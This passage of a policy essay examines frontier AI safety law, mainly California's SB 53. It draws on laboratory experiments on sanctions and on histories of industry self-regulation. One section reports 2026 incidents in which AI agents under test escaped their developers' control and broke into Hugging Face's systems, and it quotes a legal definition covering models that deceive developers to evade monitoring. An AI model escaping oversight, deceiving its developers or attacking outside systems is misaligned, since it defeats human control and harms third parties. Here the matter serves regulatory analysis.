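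Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem when a government enforces only the plans that firms draw up voluntarily. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, which makes planning worth $100,000 on average. But there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. This lowers the average value by $200,000, so the firm does not plan, because it would lose $100,000 on average even if planning itself were free.

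SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, so firm B must have one, but it can fill it with phrases like "where appropriate." A judge would then struggle to identify a breach. The court in *LabMD* similarly foresaw that a judge could not enforce an order to be "reasonable." Independent audits might even widen the gap between the two firms, because an auditor is likely to discover the test that firm A skipped but will find nothing comparable at firm B.

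Defenders can point first to what the act requires a framework to contain. Firm B's framework has to address outside testing and the industry's best practices, and a page of empty phrases might not count as a framework, which the act defines as a set of documented protocols. That argument has some force, but for each of the ten required items a developer has to describe how it "approaches" the matter, and it could do so by saying that it decides case by case.

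A legislature could require more detail. Federal rules on chemical accidents require a plant to write clear steps for eight situations, including startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. A law on AI frameworks could similarly require each developer to name its tests, say who runs them and state which result would stop a release. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the criteria are very precise, firms lose the freedom to adapt that made planning attractive. They also warn that inspectors cannot apply vague criteria consistently, and that some may read them in the firms' favor.

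Liability for false statements stops firm B from advertising that it always uses outside testers. The report it publishes with each model must also disclose how far outsiders took part, and ten reports in a row with no outside testing would embarrass the firm. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge. But a buyer of shares mostly risks his own money, whereas a dangerous model might hurt people who are not customers. Firm B's customers may be happy with a cheaper model that arrives two weeks earlier.

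### A minimum set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks these replies don't solve the main problem. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

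Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would keep the frameworks but have a federal regulator set their minimum contents. Every framework would cover five kinds of danger: weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. For each danger, the developer would describe its tests and explain why they are sufficient, name the results that trigger a response, and state when it will notify federal authorities. The framework would also have to include conditions for stopping development or release.

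Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private auditors might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never delegate the second. If the minimum included outside testing, Firm B would fail the second check even if it had kept every promise.

ARI would have the regulator study what developers do, along with government analysis and independent research, but not average industry custom or simply adopt the industry's best practices. The regulator would consider proof that a measure is feasible when setting the minimum, but could require more than has been proven feasible. The minimum could not fall below the level of safety already set, although the technical rules could loosen if advances in safety research made that possible.

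The plan would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model at the same 10^26 threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

This would fix both firm A's grievance and firm B's evasion, but it would bring back the difficulty that planning was supposed to avoid, because a regulator that sets a minimum has to know what adequate testing is. The sausage factory's inspectors could fall back on salmonella counts, but ARI's examiners would have much less to guide them in deciding how many weeks of testing are enough. A minimum that can only rise also makes an early mistake harder to correct.

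The alternative to the present state laws may be less orderly. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI complains that the criteria for blocking releases are unspecified. A developer in that position has neither a plan nor a published rule to follow. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month would instead build on the three states' approach and make it national, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. All three states have left room for such a law by letting developers meet certain duties through substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

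### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents tested SB 53 in its first year. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The European Commission has since asked about such incidents under its own rules. Pho reports that OpenAI made the hack public although SB 53 did not require it to, and that California took the position that the hack did not meet the act's reporting threshold.

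The reason is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model, but in either case only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's computers is the kind of conduct that worried the legislature, but here nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

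The duty to publish a report with each new model did not apply either, because it applies when a developer releases a model to others, and these models were still in testing. The framework duty is broader and requires a large developer to describe how it manages risks from in-house use, including models that get around oversight. So SB 53 required a plan for roughly this danger but did not require a report when the danger appeared in a milder form.

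On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to close part of the gap. It wanted the act to cover models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act.

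The request is some evidence that a firm will accept a duty before there is a settled practice of performing it. It is also narrow, and closely fits the incident OpenAI had just suffered. The quoted wording would not cover an agent that broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down without exposing confidential data. Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules because of the hack. Supporters expect plans to improve in this way, though it took a break-in at another company to prompt these changes.

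### Enforcing the plans

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, which is much closer to what SB 53 was written to punish. If OpenAI had carried out the assessments under its framework but left them out of the report on a new model, it would have failed to publish a compliant document. If it had promised the assessments and never done them, it would have broken its framework. Either way, a court would not need to decide whether the missing assessment on "loss of control" would have made anyone safer.

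It would need to decide what OpenAI had promised. A developer accused of this could reply that its framework called for the assessment only above a level of capability that the model had not reached. The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might lower the penalty but would not be a complete defense. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. There is a fair case for reading frameworks the same way, since the developer could have been clearer, but that would give developers another reason to promise less.

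A watchdog group cannot take such a dispute to court under SB 53. It has to persuade the Attorney General to sue. Bonta based his November suit against OpenAI on more general statutes, probably in part because they let him ask a judge to stop the conduct, while SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties. The other two states could not have penalized anyone in 2026, because their acts had not taken effect.

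In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues judge SB 53 by a different aim. They say the act is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and on officials to check the claims. Much depends on choices that California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The report's writers also call for a stronger system of outside evaluation and for developers to report enough about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

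From January 2027, that office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Under the definition the legislature enacted in 2025, the summary would not have to include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

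## Whether sanctions work when people disagree about the rule

A fine on one AI developer might lead its rivals to test their models more carefully or to tell the regulator less. The record of fines on frontier developers is too short to show which is more likely. Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem in laboratories, where they can change the rule, the penalty or the players' agreement one at a time.

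### A round of the public-goods game

Many of these experiments use the public-goods game, in which each player can keep money or put it into a project that benefits the whole group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the player who contributed it lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6. Each member finished with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, compared with 20 if they all kept everything.

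Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each contribute all 20 of their tokens and Dan contributes none. The project pays each player 24 tokens, so the three contributors have 24 and Dan, who kept his 20, has 44. The players then see what everyone contributed and can punish each other. Each point of punishment costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. If Ann, Ben and Carla each give Dan two points, they finish with 22 and he finishes with 26. He would have had 32 if he had contributed everything too.

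This punishment costs the group 24 tokens in all. If Dan contributes everything from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than when he was free riding, so it recovers the loss in two rounds. But if Dan thinks he did nothing wrong and punishes Ann in return, everyone just gets poorer.

### Punishing people who contribute

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In Melbourne, the average contribution was 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it. In Athens, it was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

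The cities differed much more in how they punished players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher than in how they punished free riders. Players rarely punished these contributors in Boston and Melbourne and punished them most heavily in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, they punished them as harshly as free riders. Revenge seems to explain part of this punishment. Players who were punished in one round punished contributors more in the next, although they never learned who had punished them.

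Contributors fared worst in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits a group only if strong norms of cooperation support it. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for the view that shared practice must come before enforceable rules. But the study compares students from countries that differ in many other ways, and researchers can't assign norms at random. Experiments that deliberately create disagreement provide better evidence of its effects.

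### Equal contributions or equal earnings

In a version of the game with unequal payoffs, each token in the project pays 0.5 tokens to Ann and Ben but only 0.25 to Carla and Dan. If all four contribute 20, Ann and Ben finish with 40, while Carla and Dan finish with 20, the same as they would have had without a project. If Ann and Ben contribute 18 and Carla and Dan contribute 6, everyone finishes with 26. Ann can now accuse Dan of shirking, because he contributed a third of what she did. Dan can reply that he is no better off than she is. Both arguments are reasonable, and no one in the game has the authority to decide between them.

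Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, set up this kind of conflict by giving players unequal benefits from the project. Punishment became much more likely to provoke counter-punishment, which could turn into a feud. The threat of a feud kept people contributing, but the feuds cost the group what it gained.

Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, got a more encouraging result. They first surveyed people who were not playing, who had clear but conflicting ideas of a fair contribution. Some cared about the group's total earnings, others about equality or what each person could fairly be asked to give. In the experiment, groups without punishment drifted toward free riding, while groups with punishment settled on stable contributions that differed between types of player. Reuben and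 Riedl's 2009 version shows that punishment enforced these differences, which followed ideas of equity, even though the players had no agreed rule when they started.

Retaliation probably explains much of the contrast. A group can settle on one of several defensible rules if those who dislike the chosen rule comply after being penalized, but not if they keep retaliating.

### What a conversation adds

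Players can also talk before they punish. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared agreements alone, sanctions alone and the two together. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose yield, like a fishery's, fell if they used it too heavily. Each player did best by taking more from the resource than was good for the group.

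Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, reviewed these experiments and a follow-up in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999). When players had 25 tokens each, their average returns were as follows:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain |
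| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Write their own agreement, including the fines | 93% in groups that agreed, 56% in groups that did not |

Players in the 93% groups broke their agreements only 4% of the time. Ostrom reports a defection rate of 42% in the groups that failed to agree. These samples are very small, since only six groups had the chance to write an agreement and four did. Those four may also have been more cooperative to begin with. The comparison between fining alone and talking once before fining is more convincing, because the experimenters decided which groups could talk.

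Even without fines, players were quick to scold cheats, and a complaint like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was typically enough to bring one back into line. The players had no history together and no settled norms, yet they could make a rule and hold each other to it within a single session. This is good evidence that agreement matters, but it does little to show that a long-standing habit matters too.

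Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, later tested punishment in a public-goods game with a more realistic, nonlinear payoff. Letting players punish each other did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also make agreements. Informal agreements worked much better, although they were not binding.

### Rules that players vote for and rules they are given

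Regulators seldom ask every company to agree to a rule, so it matters whether a penalty works as well when it is imposed as when the people subject to it choose it. Comparing groups that chose a rule with groups that did not would be misleading, since people who want a rule may be more willing to follow it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman avoided this problem by having players vote on whether to penalize anyone who exploited a cooperative partner. A computer then randomly decided whether to count the vote or choose the rule itself. This let them compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same penalty, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it.

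The penalty increased cooperation more when it came from the vote. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed this with a different statistical method, but found no such effect in an experiment where players' pay did not depend on how hard others worked. Perhaps a vote helps mainly by reassuring players that others will cooperate. Frontier developers might want that reassurance, since a company that delays a release for testing could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

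An imposed rule can do worse than no rule if officials rarely check. In an experiment that Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis published in 2000, Colombian villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. Five villages had no rule but could discuss the problem. In five others, the experimenters set a limit and gave each player a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection every round. The villagers with the limit harvested more than those who could talk. This suggests that a regulator who rarely inspects is a poor substitute for discussion, but it doesn't prove that outside rules fail, because the two sets of villages differed both in whether they had a rule and in whether they could talk.

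In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021) used a trust game to study what people know about the norm behind a penalty. One player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. The six conditions differed in whether the second player faced a weak penalty and whether that player learned what most people did, what most people thought was right, or neither.

*Deviant or Wrong?* reports that neither a penalty nor information about other people's views or behavior made players more generous by itself. Players became more generous when they faced the penalty and also knew what most people thought right, but only if complying was fairly cheap. When complying was expensive, combining a penalty with information about what most people did could backfire. A regulator that fines a developer for skipping outside tests may therefore do better to explain why experts think the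 tests are necessary than to announce that three of the developer's five rivals run them.

### Deciding in public what counts as wrong

The players in these games mostly had to work out for themselves what deserved punishment. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) ask what would change if a public institution told them. In their mathematical model, deterrence comes entirely from collective punishment by ordinary people, with no police and no court that can seize anyone's money.

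Suppose a seller deals regularly with two buyers. The seller gains $100 by cheating one of them but loses $60 for each buyer who then stops buying for a month, so only a boycott by both will deter the cheating. Joining a boycott costs a buyer $10, so the buyer who wasn't cheated will join only if she expects the other to do the same for her someday.

The buyers must also agree on what counts as cheating. If one considers a delivery three days late a breach and the other considers it normal, neither can count on the other's support, and the seller can deliver late at little risk. An institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable solves this problem. Both buyers can consult it, and the seller can predict what will set off a boycott.

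The institution does not need a history of sellers who deliver on time. It could announce a two-day limit that no seller had ever met, and a seller could then lose both customers after the first late delivery. But each buyer must expect the other to follow the institution's rulings. Hadfield and Weingast show that such expectations can sustain themselves once people have them, but not that people will come to have them. If nobody expects anyone else to follow the institution, ignoring it is sensible too. Similarly, Hart's judges share a habit of recognizing statutes, and that habit can support a statute that nobody yet follows.

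Buyers must also find the public classification reasonably close to their own views. A buyer who kept losing money to late deliveries, while the institution condemned only rude salesmen, would have no reason to keep joining boycotts. The model therefore needs some agreement about what is wrong, but much less than a practice theorist would require, because buyers can disagree about many cases and still do better by following one public classification.

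Hadfield and Weingast argue, in a later paper that Econlib discusses, that even governments cannot sustain the rule of law without a great deal of private enforcement. This is plausible for AI, because an attorney general has few inspectors and much of what officials learn about a developer will come from employees, customers and outside researchers. Those people can report a breach only if they can recognize one, which is easier when a statute names the required test than when it requires "appropriate" care.

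### From students to AI companies

Laboratory results vary a good deal even between versions of the same game. Alsobay, Rand, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as the length of the game and whether players could communicate. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. This study is much stronger evidence than any of the small experiments, and the variation it found makes their exact figures a poor guide to any real industry. An AI law could therefore produce more tests and still cost more than the tests were worth.

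The conflict between equal contributions and equal burdens does carry over to frontier AI. A $5 million outside test is trivial for a developer with $20 billion in revenue but a serious expense for a start-up. Ann and Dan could settle such a dispute only by punishing each other. California settled part of it by exempting smaller developers from SB 53's heavier duties, so companies know which duties apply to them, though some may think the line unfair.

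Retaliation carries over to frontier AI only in part. Dan could take three tokens from Ann for each one he spent, but a developer cannot fine the attorney general. It can sue, lobby for a weaker law or hand over as little information as possible. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) found in *State or Nature?* that groups liked formal fines, and did well with them, when the system cost nothing to set up. When it had an up-front cost, punishment by other players was more popular and more efficient. A state has an advantage here because a regulator costs little compared with what frontier developers spend. Six companies that had to build and pay for their own enforcement body would feel the cost more.

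Players in the laboratory also saw exactly what everyone had contributed. Nobody can see a developer's care that directly, so officials are likely to punish the shortfalls that are easiest to prove. For example, firm A might skip one in ten of the tests it promised, while firm B never tests. If SB 53 led to a fine for firm A but not for firm B, firm A's engineers might feel much like the punished contributors in Athens.

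The experiments are least informative about very large fines. *Deviant or Wrong?* used a deliberately weak penalty, and the Colombian villagers were unlikely to be inspected. SB 53's penalties are also weak for companies of this size, so developers' own opinion of the rule probably matters a lot in California. The much larger European fines could make a company comply with a rule it thought foolish, if it expected the Commission to detect a violation.

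Private punishment of AI developers may be harder to organize than in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Buyers in the model can take their business elsewhere for a month, but a hospital that has built its records system around one company's AI model cannot easily do so. The cloud companies that could cut off a careless developer earn a great deal from selling it computing power, and some own part of it.

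## What the history of industry self-regulation shows

Some industries have tried to police themselves for decades, with lives and large sums at stake, whereas players in a laboratory game risk a few dollars for an hour or two. Four cases are useful here because they differ in how much shared practice existed at the start and in who had the power to punish.

| | Shared practice at the start | Who could punish | What followed |
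|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical makers, from 1989 | Little beyond what the law required | Their trade association, which never expelled anyone | Members cut pollution no faster than other firms, but probably had fewer accidents |
| US nuclear utilities, from 1979 | Little among utilities, much in the navy | Fellow executives, an insurer and a federal regulator | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Gene-splicing laboratories, from 1976 | Rules for handling germs, none for engineered bacteria | The agency that paid for the research | Most laboratories complied, and the agency relaxed the rules |
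| British newspapers, from 1991 | Decades of handling complaints | A press body that could only make a paper print its ruling | Phone hacking went on until police and courts acted |

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it by 2000.

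Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programs a firm had to run, but not what results it had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases," which a company could satisfy by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can penalize each other.

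King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic release reports that federal law requires from manufacturing plants. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored about 3,600 plants by how far their releases were above or below that estimate.

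The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but the faster progress after 1990 came from firms outside the program. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to protect themselves, since a member accused of negligence could cite the codes in its defense.

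The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms. The claim that members improved no faster than non-members is therefore much better supported than the claim that the program slowed them down.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

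Any such study is difficult because firms choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help, which makes the program look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, explains how they dealt with this. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and when it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Any change at the Louisiana plant should then come from the program and not from conditions there that led Dow to join.

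This method works only if Dow's engineers in New Jersey don't share useful knowledge with their colleagues in Louisiana. That is a strong assumption, though the draft describes statistical checks on it. Both studies also rely on self-reported data from plants. But neither found that the program reduced pollution, as its supporters had promised it would.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

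The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much better result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Members' plants had them more often, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 elsewhere. But after adjusting for the kind of firm that joined, the economists estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program and 1.32 with it, a drop of 69%.

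That estimate is shaky because it implies that members' plants would otherwise have been almost four times as dangerous as non-members' plants, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient test. When they compared similar plants instead, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The program probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

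Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between safety and pollution by what each costs a firm. An explosion destroys equipment, brings lawsuits and raises insurance premiums, so a company that prevents one saves money. Prevention often begins with managers paying attention, which Responsible Care encouraged by requiring chief executives to sign the yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had good reason to cooperate, since they were the ones who would get hurt.

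Cutting toxic releases usually means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. Many of the chemicals were legal to release, so a firm that spent the money often got little back. The program seems to have worked when companies only needed reminding of something already in their interest, but not when they had to spend money for other people's benefit.

### What outside certification changed

The association tried checks by industry peers before it turned to outsiders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe two tests of members' openness by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization. In 1992 the group called 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies the program required them to make public. Of the 58% that responded, only 17% answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, after peer review had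 begun, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

Peer review was optional and not very thorough. Reviewers checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for chemical spills during transport, but not whether the plan was any good, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Many critics had blamed the program's failures on the lack of outside checks, so the requirement was a good test of their explanation. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation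 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

The 2014 draft suggests that certification added little to safety because plants already had their own reasons to be safe. It also notes that government rules had caught up with the program by 2002. Another likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a plant with well-kept documents could pass without reducing what it released. Illinois's audits of AI developers could run into the same problem.

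From 1991, chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and deliver to customers, had a stricter program than the manufacturers did. Nash reports that the distributors' association ended three memberships in 1995 because the firms would not send their environmental policies to an outside checker, and nine more when firms refused on-site inspections. Distributors accepted the stricter program for commercial reasons, not because they were more public-spirited than the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit the firms that handled their products, and a distributor that failed could lose its suppliers. One strict inspection was easier for distributors to accept than a different one from every supplier.

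These firms were expelled for refusing inspection, which is much easier to prove than poor performance. Nash had no data on whether the distributors' program made anyone safer. The program does show that a trade association can expel members when their business partners care about the result.

### Reactors and their owners' shared reputation

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees gave the fullest account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' fear that one more serious accident at any company's plant could end the whole industry.

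The utilities had little good practice of their own to write down. Many had run reactors much as they ran coal plants, fixing equipment when it broke. INPO hired veterans of the navy's nuclear program, including Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus*, who became INPO's first president. They brought the navy's insistence on drills, written procedures and learning from small mistakes. The practice existed before the rules did, but in the navy rather than at the utilities that had to follow the rules.

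About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members are on loan from other utilities. The team watches the control room, interviews staff and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president would show the chief executives how every plant had done. Rees describes this as powerful pressure, because the executives knew each other and none wanted to rank last. The utilities' mutual insurance company also requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

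The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed that embarrassment was not always enough. INPO had criticized its owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and let the plant restart in 1989.

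The company's board acted only after the government had closed its plant, though supporters of peer pressure can point out that INPO criticized the people who ran the company, while a regulator might have stopped at the sleeping operators. Rees himself called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," a phrase King and Lenox quote when they compare INPO with Responsible Care. They add that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO's members therefore knew that bad grades might not stay private.

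American reactors averaged about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and placed inspectors at every plant after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in a draft paper that nearly all firms join programs of this kind at once, so researchers have no outsiders to compare them with.

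Later critics have objected to the secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from the public, reasoning that INPO would otherwise stop sharing them. Ten years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage. People living near the plant could not read INPO's reviews, so they had no way to judge how good the reviews were.

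King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, which made it easier for them to cooperate. Frontier developers compete fiercely, which looks like a serious obstacle to copying INPO, though some evidence suggests that competition matters less than it seems. Around 2000, many American utilities sold their reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at those plants and by some measures improved. However, the new owners had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing, and the plants they bought already had two decades of INPO routines in place.

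### Gene splicing before anyone knew the risks

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

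About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They had no accidents to study and disagreed sharply about the danger. They agreed to match precautions to a rough guess at the risk, and to revise the guess as they learned more. Lawyers at the meeting helped focus their attention by explaining how much a laboratory might owe if it made someone ill.

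The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biology in the United States, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which meant airlocks and sealed cabinets of the kind used for the deadliest germs. A second scale covered the bacteria. At its EK2 level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for cloning random pieces of mouse DNA, and they banned some experiments outright.

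The physical levels drew on decades of experience with dangerous germs, including the army's work on biological weapons. The second scale had no such history, and when the scientists at Asilomar called for crippled bacteria, nobody had a suitable strain. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year building one that could not live without chemicals supplied in the laboratory, and researchers who needed EK2 had to wait for it.

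NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the work. Each university had to set up a committee to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that they had cloned a rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but they still had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee. A few years later Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

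Neither researcher could argue that the rules were unfair for being new, because NIH had published them and made them a condition of funding that nobody had to accept. Companies that took no NIH funding could ignore the rules, although many said they would comply. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules, with some additions, binding on every laboratory in the city, including those without NIH funding.

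The evidence soon became more reassuring. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

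Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest support for enforcing rules before a practice forms. The rules were specific, scientists followed them, and officials were willing to relax them. But the danger turned out to be small, so the case is weak evidence on whether the rules prevented any harm. The scientists who designed them also already had a shared background, having trained in similar laboratories, published in the same journals and depended on the same funder, NIH. Frontier developers have no equivalent funder, because private investors pay for most of their work.

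Critics of Asilomar add that the scientists chose which questions to discuss and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Experts who write their own rules may deal strictly with the dangers they have in mind but leave out others.

### Newspapers that had a code and broke it

British newspapers had the longest history of self-regulation in this group. In 1953, publishers set up a council to hear complaints, after a royal commission recommended one. It never won much respect, and in 1990 a government committee gave the press a last chance to avoid a law. The newspapers replaced the council with the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991. Publishers funded the PCC, and a committee of editors wrote its code of practice.

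Editors had agreed to the Press Complaints Commission's code in advance, and everyone in the trade knew what it contained. The code restricted the interception of private telephone calls, but the Commission could not fine anyone or compel anyone to give evidence. Its main penalty was to make a newspaper print the ruling against it, and a publisher could avoid even this by leaving the system. Northern & Shell, the owner of the *Daily Express*, was outside it by 2011.

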